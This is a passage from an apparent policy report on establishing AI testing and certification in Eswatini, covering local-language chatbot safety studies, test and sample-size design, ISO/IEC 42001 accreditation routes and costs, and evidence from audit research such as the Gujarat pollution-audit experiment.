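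### Faults that appear only in local use

An AI answer can be fluent, polite and harmless in most of the world but wrong for the person who asked. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, studied this in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions in English and Hausa on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and judged the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines. In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop the medicine. The correct answer is no, because treatment takes six months and stopping early helps the disease become resistant.

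Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. The researchers chose them because many clinics have unreliable connections, and these are the models their staff can use. The sixth was a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available, which runs on its supplier's servers. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful).

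The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. They gave harmful answers 5% of the time in English and 38% of the time in Hausa, though the Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled the raters' disagreements. Two of these models had extra medical training, but this gave them no advantage in Hausa. One model answered some of the Hausa questions in Swahili, which most Hausa speakers would not understand.

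The frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, with no harmful answers, and the researchers conclude that the fault lies with the small models and not with the language. The case against the small models is convincing, but there is very little evidence for ruling out the language. Six models answering 12 questions in two languages would give 144 answers, but the study has 128 because some requests to the frontier model returned errors. The published averages add up exactly if the frontier model's only scored answers were to the four tuberculosis questions in each language. A model that gave harmful advice three times in ten would give none on four questions about a quarter of the time.

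It was reasonable to leave the missing answers out of a study of medical knowledge, but they matter to a mother with a feverish child. If a chatbot gives excellent advice but one request in ten fails or times out at a rural clinic, a laboratory should record that as a fault of the service.

Local advice can also improve a model. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models tuned for Nigeria with the originals on 200 questions. One was tuned on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health, and the other on more than 9,000 about vaccination. The maternal health model had half as many critical issues as the original, and clinicians preferred it in 78% of cases, although its overall score rose by only about 5%. A small change in the average can therefore hide a large change in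 the most serious errors. The researchers work for HelpMum, the Nigerian organisation that developed the models, so an independent repeat would be useful.

A service can also cost more in a local language. Language models break text into *tokens*, which are short pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), isiZulu needs 2.3 to 2.9 times as many tokens as English for the same text. If siSwati is similar, a service that costs $1,000 a month in English would cost well over $2,000 in siSwati. It would also be slower and have less room for a long conversation, and an accuracy score measures none of these problems.

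### How a laboratory could run a test

A useful test starts with one specific use rather than with AI in siSwati generally. The laboratory in Mbabane might choose a chatbot that answers patients' questions about tuberculosis and fever in children. It should test the version patients will use, through the same app and on the same sort of phone and connection. Before seeing any answers, the team has to write down what counts as a failure. An answer might fail if it contradicts Eswatini's treatment guidelines, leaves out an urgent referral, recommends a medicine that public clinics don't stock, comes in the wrong language, or takes more than a minute to arrive.

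Nurses and patients who speak siSwati should then write the questions, preferably from memories of real conversations. Translating an English list word for word is quicker but can spoil the test. In the joint safety test, translated prompts still contained English names and references to Japanese celebrities. One Cantonese prompt was meant to request something illegal, copying a T.S. Eliot poem, but Canadian reviewers found that this was legal in Canada, where his copyright had expired. Gabriel and colleagues made a similar mistake within Nigeria. One of their Hausa questions confused the models because it used *agbo*, a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy.

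A planned Namibian test is a sensible one to copy. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes 600 English sentences, translated by native speakers into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. For 30 sentences in each language, a second translator works independently, which shows how much two good translators differ. The designers mark 180 sentences as a blind set but intend to publish these too. A laboratory that wants to reuse its questions should keep some of them private, so that they don't end up in the next model's training data.

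People have to mark at least some of the answers. Two markers should first agree on definitions, then work separately without knowing which model wrote each answer. In the Hausa study, the raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 83% of cases. But most answers were plainly harmless, so the raters would often have agreed by chance, and after correcting for this their agreement was poor (0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned unintelligible or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater thought nonsense was harmless, while the other thought that a sick child who got nonsense instead of a referral had come to harm. The second view seems right for a health service, but the laboratory should settle the definition before testing starts, because the choice can change the result by many points.

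An automated grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, can save a lot of time, but its mistakes are hard to see. In the joint safety test, people found 81 of 400 Japanese answers from one model unacceptable, and the grader flagged only 41 of them. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. It often missed harmful content that followed a warning at the start of an answer. The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Kiswahili was not among the six, but the Kenyan reviewers still found errors in both directions, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that a grader is reliable.

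The laboratory should therefore have its nurses check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, as well as the ones it failed. If they check only the failures, they will find acceptable answers that the grader wrongly failed, but not faulty answers that it wrongly passed.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the chatbot really fails on 5% of questions in English and 10% in siSwati. Twice as many failures would matter a great deal to patients, but a small test could easily miss the difference. Two choices determine how large the test has to be. The laboratory accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, in either direction, which gives the figure 1.96 in the formula below. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which gives 0.842. The average of the two failure rates is 0.075, and the number of prompts in each language is

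n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

The numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the laboratory needs about 435 prompts in each language, or 870 answers in all. At three minutes an answer, marking them all would take each of two nurses about 44 hours.

With only 100 prompts in each language, the laboratory would detect the difference about a quarter of the time, so it would probably report "no significant difference" for a chatbot that fails siSwati speakers twice as often. Detecting smaller differences takes many more prompts. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 7% one takes about 2,200 in each language.

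The prompts must also be independent. Eighty-seven questions in five wordings each don't count as 435 independent prompts, because a model that doesn't know how long tuberculosis treatment lasts will probably fail all five wordings of that question. Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce the number of prompts needed. About 160 pairs could be enough if every question that fails in English also fails in siSwati, but pairing doesn't help if failures in the two languages are unrelated. The team won't know which pattern is closer to the actual one until it has run a pilot.

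A report should give a range as well as a single figure. If 22 of 435 answers fail in English and 44 of 435 fail in siSwati, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 8.6. A minister can conclude that the chatbot is worse in siSwati, but not that it fails exactly twice as often. The laboratory should also ask at least some of the questions several times, since a model can get the same question right one time and wrong the next.

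Making a test more precise does not always make it more useful. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) reports one older model's results in Swahili on tests of different sizes. The model's scores varied by about 1.9 percentage points from run to run with 50 items and by only 0.4 with 500, though the decline in between was uneven. But the task was to choose between three options, and the model's accuracy stayed close to 33% throughout, so the larger test gave stronger evidence that the model was guessing.

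### Testing from outside Africa

Even if these findings are right, they may not show a need for a laboratory in Mbabane, because most of the evidence so far comes from tests that could be run from anywhere. Ojo and colleagues tested two commercial models over the internet, at a cost of about $2,500 each. In the joint safety test, Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and Kenya's reviewers read the Kiswahili answers afterwards. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, drew on 320 participants from Zindi, an online community.

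This is a good argument, and it seems to be right for a chatbot on a fast connection. These tests require knowledge of the language and the subject, and a nurse in Manzini can mark answers for a laboratory in London or Singapore as easily as for a local one. The foreign laboratory would probably also have better statisticians. None of the larger projects has made siSwati a priority, but a ministry could solve that by paying for the test.

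Remote testing works less well for faults that depend on local conditions. A tester in Singapore with a fast connection won't see requests time out in a clinic in the Lubombo region, or learn that the staff there have replaced the chatbot with a small offline model that a nephew installed. Testing the speech system on clean recordings from volunteers won't reveal that it fails in a waiting room with a crying baby and a radio. A tester can read the treatment guidelines from abroad, but has to ask the pharmacist which medicines the clinic had in stock last week.

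A bank or hospital may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send confidential records of the real cases behind a scoring system to another country. Someone in Eswatini could examine them on site.

People also use systems in ways that no list of prompts includes. Suppose the chatbot correctly advises a patient, in good siSwati, to go to hospital today. She may not go if the bus fare is a week's wages, and a nurse who trusts the chatbot may not think to ask whether she can afford it. A tester would discover this only by spending some days at the clinic and following what happened after the chatbot answered. This work requires a siSwati speaker and a few willing patients, but very little laboratory equipment.

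## Whether others would accept the certificates

A siSwati test can help a ministry in Mbabane even if nobody abroad trusts the testers. But a certificate's main purpose is to convince somebody who didn't see the testing. If the lender in Manzini shows one to a bank in Slovenia, the bank has to decide whether to believe a certifier it has probably never heard of.

The partners make certification depend on validated assessment methods, qualified personnel and suitable accreditation. Validating a method means showing that it measures what it is supposed to and that a second team would get about the same result. Qualified personnel have the education, work experience and audit practice required by the rules for their job. Accreditation adds an outside check on the methods and personnel. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on which service the centre wants to offer, since each has its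 own rules.

| Service | Rules for the body offering it | What a good result covers | Position in Eswatini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying AI management | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | How an organisation manages AI | ESWASA has accreditation for ISO 9001 only |
| Certifying AI systems | ISO/IEC 17065 | The system itself | No accredited body |
| Testing AI systems | ISO/IEC 17025 | The results of a particular test | Accredited laboratories, but none for AI or software |
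| Certifying people | ISO/IEC 17024 | One person's skills | No accredited body |

The last column follows the list of accredited organisations in Eswatini kept by SADCAS, the regional accreditor. ESWASA is the only certifier on it.

### ESWASA's present accreditation

ESWASA holds accreditation certificate QMS-CERT 005, valid from 2 September 2022 to 1 September 2027. SADCAS's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) covers the certification of quality management systems to ISO 9001 in five industries: food, drinks and tobacco; chemicals; pharmaceuticals; metals; and health and social work. The schedule includes nothing on AI, software or information technology. It also omits finance, so the accreditation would not cover even an ordinary quality certificate for the Manzini lender.

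ESWASA's existing accreditation from SADCAS is still a useful start. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems, also applies to certifiers of AI management systems. SADCAS has already examined how ESWASA handles contracts, records, complaints and appeals under those rules, so ESWASA would be adding a service to its existing certification work. But ESWASA has to renew the accreditation within weeks of the AI summit planned for July 2027, and the same few managers may have to prepare for both.

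### The people ESWASA would need

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems. Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
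- ten audit days or three full management system audits in the last five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor.

ESWASA's auditors probably have the audit practice, because ISO 9001 audits count towards it. But someone who has spent a career auditing canneries won't have the required four years in information technology. AICE Africa's engineers may have the technical experience, but they probably haven't done the audits. So the partners' staff could together meet every requirement without any one person meeting them all.

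Training engineers as auditors is quicker than giving ISO 9001 auditors the technical experience, which would take four years. An engineer who finished AICE's first course in 2021 and has worked in the field since could take the auditor training and join ESWASA's ISO 9001 audits as a trainee, which might take a few months.

Finding someone to lead the team is harder. A lead auditor must have taken part in at least three audits under a colleague who has already done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until about the end of 2027, information security audits can count instead, but ESWASA's accreditation is for quality management. ESWASA will probably have to bring in an experienced lead auditor or send someone to work with a foreign certifier for a while.

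ESWASA would need at least three suitable people, or would have to hire some by the day. The people who review audit reports and handle appeals need qualifications similar to an auditor's, and the person who hears an appeal can't be the one who did the audit or made the decision.

AICE Africa can't do the audits for ESWASA, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation. ESWASA can contract an individual AICE engineer as an external auditor or technical expert. An engineer can start sooner as a technical expert than as an auditor, but must work alongside an auditor, and the expert's hours don't count towards the required audit time. The skills transfer that the partners plan is therefore close to a requirement for ESWASA's accreditation.

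The rules also give some support to the case for local auditors. A certifier must consider language and culture when choosing an audit team. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the Indian accreditor NABCB's checklist for applicants, includes this requirement. Every auditor must also know the business practices and risks of the client's sector.

### The first client and the witnessed audits

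SADCAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Management Systems/Product/Persons Certification Bodies* (2025) requires a certifier applying for accreditation to have already completed at least one certification. SADCAS reviews the certifier's documents, visits its office and *witnesses* audits, meaning that an assessor watches them in person. The certifier must separately have a competent person watch each new auditor at work, so an audit could have two observers.

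This makes it hard to find a first client. The client has to open its files to a new team and, unless the centre offers the audit free, pay for a certificate not yet backed by accreditation. ESWASA also needs SADCAS's written permission to certify outside its present classifications. A hospital that uses the siSwati chatbot might be an easier first client than a lender, since ESWASA is already accredited in the health sector, though for a different standard.

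SADCAS then has to establish that it is competent to judge the application. If a certifier applies for a scope that is not on SADCAS's list, SADCAS staff review the request and can refer it to an advisory committee. They also check whether SADCAS has suitable assessors and can do the assessment within a year. In some cases SADCAS can borrow assessors from outside the region, and the applicant pays their fees and travel.

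### Who offers this accreditation now

SADCAS does not appear to offer accreditation for AI management systems. Its *Checklist ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2024) has boxes for quality, environment, workplace safety, two kinds of food safety, and "other", where AI would have to go. SADCAS (2026) reported in a newsletter that some of its administrators had attended an AI workshop in South Africa, and the July issue from SADCAS (2026) had an article on AI and the future of accreditation. These suggest interest, but SADCAS would need much more than that to have a team that can assess an AI auditor.

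There is no clear sign of an AI programme at SANAS, South Africa's accreditor, either. The South African Bureau of Standards is much larger than ESWASA and certifies organisations for information security, which is closely related to AI management. But its list of services, *Certification & Audit*, does not include ISO/IEC 42001.

African certifiers may already be issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with or without accreditation, but none seems to be widely known for it. Foreign firms are further ahead. BSI, a British certifier, has ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from American, British and Dutch accreditors (BSI, 2026). It announced the British and Dutch accreditations in Johannesburg, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). An organisation in Eswatini that wants an accredited certificate today would probably have to hire a foreign firm like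 BSI.

Canada's experience is encouraging because its accreditor started before every rule was final. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, describes how the Standards Council of Canada began a pilot before ISO had published ISO/IEC 42001. Half of the pilot assessed an organisation's management of AI, and the other half reviewed AI products and services. The council used the results to train its assessors and decide what evidence to demand, then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. Singapore's accreditor, SAC, also opened its programme using a late draft, as its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* shows.

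SADCAS could run a similar pilot with ESWASA as the certifier. It would have one advantage over Canada, because the rules are now final, but far fewer AI specialists. The Canadians also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is too general for high-risk uses unless a sector scheme adds criteria that an auditor can test. The second Manzini lender and its 10% limit are an example of this problem.

ESWASA could also apply to a foreign accreditor. The region has a precedent, since the South African Bureau of Standards has accreditation from the Dutch accreditor as well as from SANAS. This might be the fastest route to a certificate that foreign buyers recognise, but it would be awkward for a centre whose founders want Africa to rely less on outside institutions.

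### The laboratory's separate route

A testing laboratory applies for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of its staff, the validity of its methods and the reliability of its results. It does not need accreditation as a certifier. Accreditation is limited to specific kinds of tests, so approval to check a chatbot's tuberculosis advice in siSwati would not cover testing a credit model.

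To claim that it can test whether a chatbot is "safe", the laboratory would have to write down its whole method, including the chatbot's version and settings, and show that the method works, for instance by having a second pair of nurses mark the same answers. If the two pairs agreed as poorly as the raters in the Hausa study did, an assessor should reject the method.

A laboratory that reports a pass or a fail must also decide how to treat uncertainty. If it allows a failure rate of up to 5% and asks a chatbot 435 questions, the chatbot passes with 21 failures or fewer. A chatbot whose true failure rate is 6% would still pass about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail about as often. The laboratory could ask more questions or require a clearer margin before it reports a pass, but it has to choose the rule and tell the client.

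Laboratories usually also test the same sample as other laboratories and compare results. A water laboratory, for example, can post a bottle of its sample to another laboratory. There is no obvious partner for testing a siSwati chatbot, though a university in South Africa could mark the same answers. The joint tests run by the international network that includes Kenya are a possible model.

Eswatini has people who know how to work this way. SADCAS's list includes the national tuberculosis laboratory and several water and chemical laboratories. A quality manager from one of them could be as useful to the centre as another machine learning engineer.

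If the centre wants to certify AI systems as well as test them, it will need a certification scheme with equally exact criteria. SADCAS's rules require such a scheme to use a demonstrably suitable method and to state which failures prevent a certificate. The partners' condition of "validated methods" will be hardest to meet for certification, because the international standards for testing AI are still unfinished.

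### Ten years in Botswana

The Botswana Bureau of Standards began seeking accreditation for its certification unit in 2015 and received it on 3 March 2025, after what SADCAS (2025) calls "numerous challenges". The accreditation was for ISO 9001, a standard that auditors everywhere know well, and the bureau is in Gaborone, the same city as SADCAS.

Ten years is probably too pessimistic a forecast for ESWASA, which already has the basic accreditation that Botswana spent those years obtaining. SADCAS also doesn't explain Botswana's delay, some of which may have had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task. But both ESWASA and SADCAS would be doing this for the first time. Few others seem to have gone through even the ordinary process, since ESWASA got accreditation number 005 for quality certification in 2022 and Botswana got number 007 two and a half years later.

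Having an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 service in Mbabane before 2029 would be fast progress. The partners have to find the auditors, get a lead auditor through three audits, complete a first certification and persuade SADCAS to open a new scope, and most of these steps depend on the one before.

### How recognition crosses a border

The bank in Slovenia does not need to investigate ESWASA if it trusts the system behind the certificate. Accreditors examine one another in *peer evaluations*. An accreditor that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent for the relevant scopes. SADCAS vouches for ESWASA, and foreign accreditors have checked SADCAS.

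Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide arrangement since 1 January 2026. It replaced ILAC, which covered laboratories, and IAF, which covered certifiers, and merged their arrangements into one. IAF promised in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) that existing accreditations would keep their recognition during the change and that the old marks would stay valid.

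Accreditors gain international recognition separately for each scope. SADCAS (2024) listed four kinds of management system for which it had this recognition: quality, environment, workplace safety and food safety. It gained recognition for food safety in October 2021, after the African regional body approved it in September. Certificates under these four were recognised in 69 economies. SADCAS would have to go through the process again for AI. Until then it could perhaps accredit ESWASA for ISO/IEC 42001, but a foreign buyer would have no assurance from other accreditors that SADCAS had done this well.

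Even full recognition does not oblige anyone to accept a certificate. DAkkS (2026), the German accreditor, notes that mutual recognition follows only when a law or contract refers to the arrangement. As of April 2026, Germany had not joined the new organisation because European accreditors wanted changes to its statutes first. Tsabedze reported that when ESWASA won its ISO 9001 accreditation, the commerce minister said its certificates would be accepted internationally. That is broadly how the system is meant to work, but a foreign buyer can still ask for a certificate from a firm it knows.

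### The EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the European Union's AI Act, whoever issues it. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system is presumed to meet certain requirements if it follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these. It covers how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, while the Act addresses the risks a particular system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European committees have been writing a separate standard for quality management under the Act.

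The certificate could still save some work. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, and a firm with a good ISO/IEC 42001 record will already have many of the documents. If a developer in Mbabane sold a credit-scoring model to the Slovenian bank, the model would count as high-risk and would have to be assessed against the Act's own requirements. The Act allows the developer to do that assessment itself for this kind of system.

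Some other systems, including many medical devices that use AI, need an outside assessor called a notified body. ESWASA could take on that role only if the EU had an agreement with Eswatini that allowed it, and there doesn't seem to be one. None of this affects the Manzini lender as long as it uses its model only on borrowers in Eswatini.

### Who would pay for a certificate

Small firms in Eswatini struggle to pay even for ordinary certification. Mlangeni (2022) wrote in *A Universal Access to Quality Standards for All* that it could cost more than $11,000. Setting up quality management for two groups of honey and cayenne pepper processors cost another $5,700, which the United Nations Development Programme covered. At best, officials could bring the price of certification down to about $1,300, which was still hard for the firms to afford.

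The Ingelo scheme was a response to this problem. After a visit to Kenya, the planners divided certification into three levels, so that a small producer could begin with local recognition and work up to a full quality management system. ESWASA also wrote a simpler standard for cottage industries. Progress has been slow. When the scheme launched in November 2024, the first 20 firms were due to get certificates between late 2025 and early 2026. In late February 2026 there were 23 firms, and the organisers were still auditing and training them.

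Some buyers have an obvious reason to care about Ingelo. Shoprite alone has 25 stores in Eswatini, according to UNDP, and a jam maker can weigh the chance of being stocked there against the fee. It is harder to name a comparable buyer in AI. Borrowers in Manzini are unlikely to choose a lender by its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and most of them will never have heard of the standard.

The cost to ESWASA also matters. As a rough illustration, suppose its three qualified people cost E1.8 million a year, and each client needs ten days of auditing over three years at E12,000 a day. Each client would pay an average of E40,000 a year, so ESWASA would need 45 clients to cover the salaries. If the three spent two thirds of their time on other paid audits, it would need 15. ESWASA would also need insurance or something equivalent, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires cover in proportion to the clients' turnover,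 and having one large bank as a client could make that cover expensive.

For a lender that makes 2,000 loans a year, E40,000 comes to E20 a loan. That is affordable if a foreign bank or a regulator asks for the certificate, but hard to justify otherwise. A three-person startup would probably not pay it. Donors could subsidise the first few audits, but somebody has to pay for the surveillance audits after the project ends.

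The government is the most plausible early source of demand. It plans to add 90 digital services, and it could require suppliers of the riskier ones to have a certificate. The suppliers would pass the cost on to taxpayers. A foreign supplier might already have a certificate from BSI or one of its competitors, in which case ESWASA would gain no business. Banks are the other likely customers, especially those with foreign lenders or parent companies.

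International recognition may not matter much at first for certificates used only locally. The supermarkets can accept an Ingelo mark because they have met the producers and know who did the audits. The health ministry and a few banks could accept certificates from a modest AI scheme on the same basis, and the scheme could start with an inventory of systems and one properly designed test. MHM Advisory's Jose Costa warned about cheap certificates without accreditation, since nobody has checked the certifier's competence or impartiality. ESWASA would have to say openly that its early certificates were unaccredited. Before designing anything, it could ask the ministry and the banks which evidence they would accept and what they would pay for it.

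## Whether audits change conduct and assessors can be independent

A bank or ministry that asks for a certificate presumably hopes that certified organisations treat people better than uncertified ones do. Researchers have studied whether this is true for older quality, environmental and workplace safety standards, which work much like ISO/IEC 42001.

### How selection misleads

Certified lenders can have a lower rate of wrongful rejections than uncertified ones even if certification has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 40 lenders in southern Africa, ten are careful and wrongly reject 4% of creditworthy applicants, and thirty are careless and wrongly reject 8%. If only the careful lenders get certificates, and they change nothing about how they lend, the certified group's rate will be half that of the others. Someone comparing the two groups might wrongly credit certification for the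 difference.

The certificate could still help a bank in this case, because it identifies the careful lenders. But it would do nothing for the farmers, so a government that paid for certificates to protect them would be wasting its money.

Worse performers can also be the ones that seek certification. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* found that, among some 59,000 facilities, a fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's likelihood of certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, for the next three years. If lenders similarly seek certificates after a scandal, certified lenders could look worse than the rest even if certification improves their conduct.

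### Workplace safety, quality and pollution

The best evidence in favour of certification is on workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American government data on injuries. The standard was OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001. According to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces.

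The study found that workplaces seeking certification were already safer than comparable ones. To separate this from the effect of the certificate, the researchers matched certified workplaces with others that had looked about equally likely to seek one, then compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose certified workplaces went from 50 cases a year to 36, while their matches went from 50 to 45. The certified workplaces would probably have reached 45 anyway, so only the drop from 45 to 36, or 20%, would be attributed to certification. The researchers estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

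These effects are large and the method is good, but it can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the dangerous machines. The certificates also came from some of the world's largest certifiers, so the result may not hold for ESWASA, which would be a small certifier new to the subject.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification, along with higher productivity and profits, among 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. The gains were larger where production was complex and a fault in one step quickly affected the next. That might be encouraging for organisations that automate many decisions, though a listed manufacturer has far more staff and money than a lender in Manzini.

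A Spanish survey, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 others, and its results were less encouraging.

| Accidents per 1,000 workers | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant, and the certified companies had the higher rate. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because the table doesn't match companies by industry, and the researchers found that companies in more dangerous industries were more likely to be certified. The averages also appear to count every company equally, so one death in a company with five workers counts as 200 per 1,000. About five such deaths among the certified companies would explain the whole gap. Some managers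 may also have confused certification with ordinary legal compliance, since 37% of the companies were certified, which seems high for a survey in which more than half had fewer than 50 workers.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and payroll. Their injury rates also fell slightly, according to the summary by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues. These results are good for owners and workers, but they don't show whether customers got better products.

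The environmental evidence is the most worrying for the centre. Among more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, regulators fined plants that had obtained ISO 14001 certificates as often as similar plants that had not. Plants that sought certificates after being fined may have wanted to improve, or to have a certificate to show inspectors.

### How far these results apply to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a study like the American one, which drew on 22 years of certificates. ISO published the standard in December 2023, so no certificate is more than three years old. Researchers would also need a measure of harm that certified and uncertified organisations record in the same way, such as the injuries American employers have to record. Lenders in Manzini don't have to record which farmers they wrongly turned away.

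Information security is probably the field closest to AI management, and it has a similar measurement problem. A company that installs better monitoring will discover more break-ins, so its record can get worse as its security improves. In the Manzini example, the first lender has 40 wrongful rejections of rural applicants on file because it ran a trial, while the third has a clean record because it never checked.

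Who suffers from a fault probably matters more than the subject of the standard. An injured worker costs the employer sick pay, lost output and perhaps higher insurance premiums, so managers have good reason to remove hazards they find. When a factory pollutes a river, most of the harm falls on people downstream. The wrongly rejected farmer is in a similar position to those people, because the lender loses a little interest without noticing, while the farmer may lose a season. For this kind of AI, the Mexican result may be a better guide than the American one.

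An AI system that wastes the organisation's own money is more like the dangerous machine. ISO/IEC 42001 might therefore be quite good at reducing faults that hurt the organisation itself but rather bad at reducing those that hurt only outsiders. This is a guess based on other fields, but a government could act on it at little expense by setting limits for faults that hurt only outsiders and leaving companies to manage the faults that hurt themselves.

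### The Gujarat experiment

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. To prevent abuse, an audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

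Prices also suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory involved, cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the factories, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

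1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

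To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also rechecked some factories that had stayed in it. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air) were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

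| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement in Gujarat came from changing the terms of auditors' work rather than from finding better auditors.

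Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limits rose only from 57% to 60%, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the average effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

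The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, and in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus mattered. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if the experiment had run longer.

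Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which factory.

### What Eswatini could copy

Clients usually choose and pay the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 too, so ESWASA would have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's old auditors. But factories in Gujarat could shop around for an easy auditor among more than 30 competing firms, whereas a lender in Eswatini that wanted an easier audit would have to look abroad, because ESWASA is the country's only accredited certifier. Having only one certifier also means that Eswatini can't assign certifiers at random.

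It could copy the rechecks. If ESWASA had 15 clients and paid an outside auditor E12,000 a day to recheck three of them each year, at two days each, the rechecks would cost E72,000 a year, or E4,800 for each of the 15 clients. A levy on all clients could pay for this, and someone other than ESWASA should choose which three are rechecked. Risk assessments are harder to recheck than pollution readings, which have a right answer. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a lender's risk assessment was thorough enough, so the rechecks would catch an auditor who never opened the files more reliably than one who was too generous.

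Repeat checks would work better for the proposed laboratory. If two nurses had marked 870 answers from the siSwati chatbot, another two could mark a random fifth of them in about nine hours each. The laboratory could publish how often the two pairs agreed.

Better audits may not change much unless somebody acts on them. Factory owners in Gujarat knew the regulator could cut off their electricity, but Eswatini has no AI law that would give lenders a similar reason to fear an honest report.

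### EswasaOne

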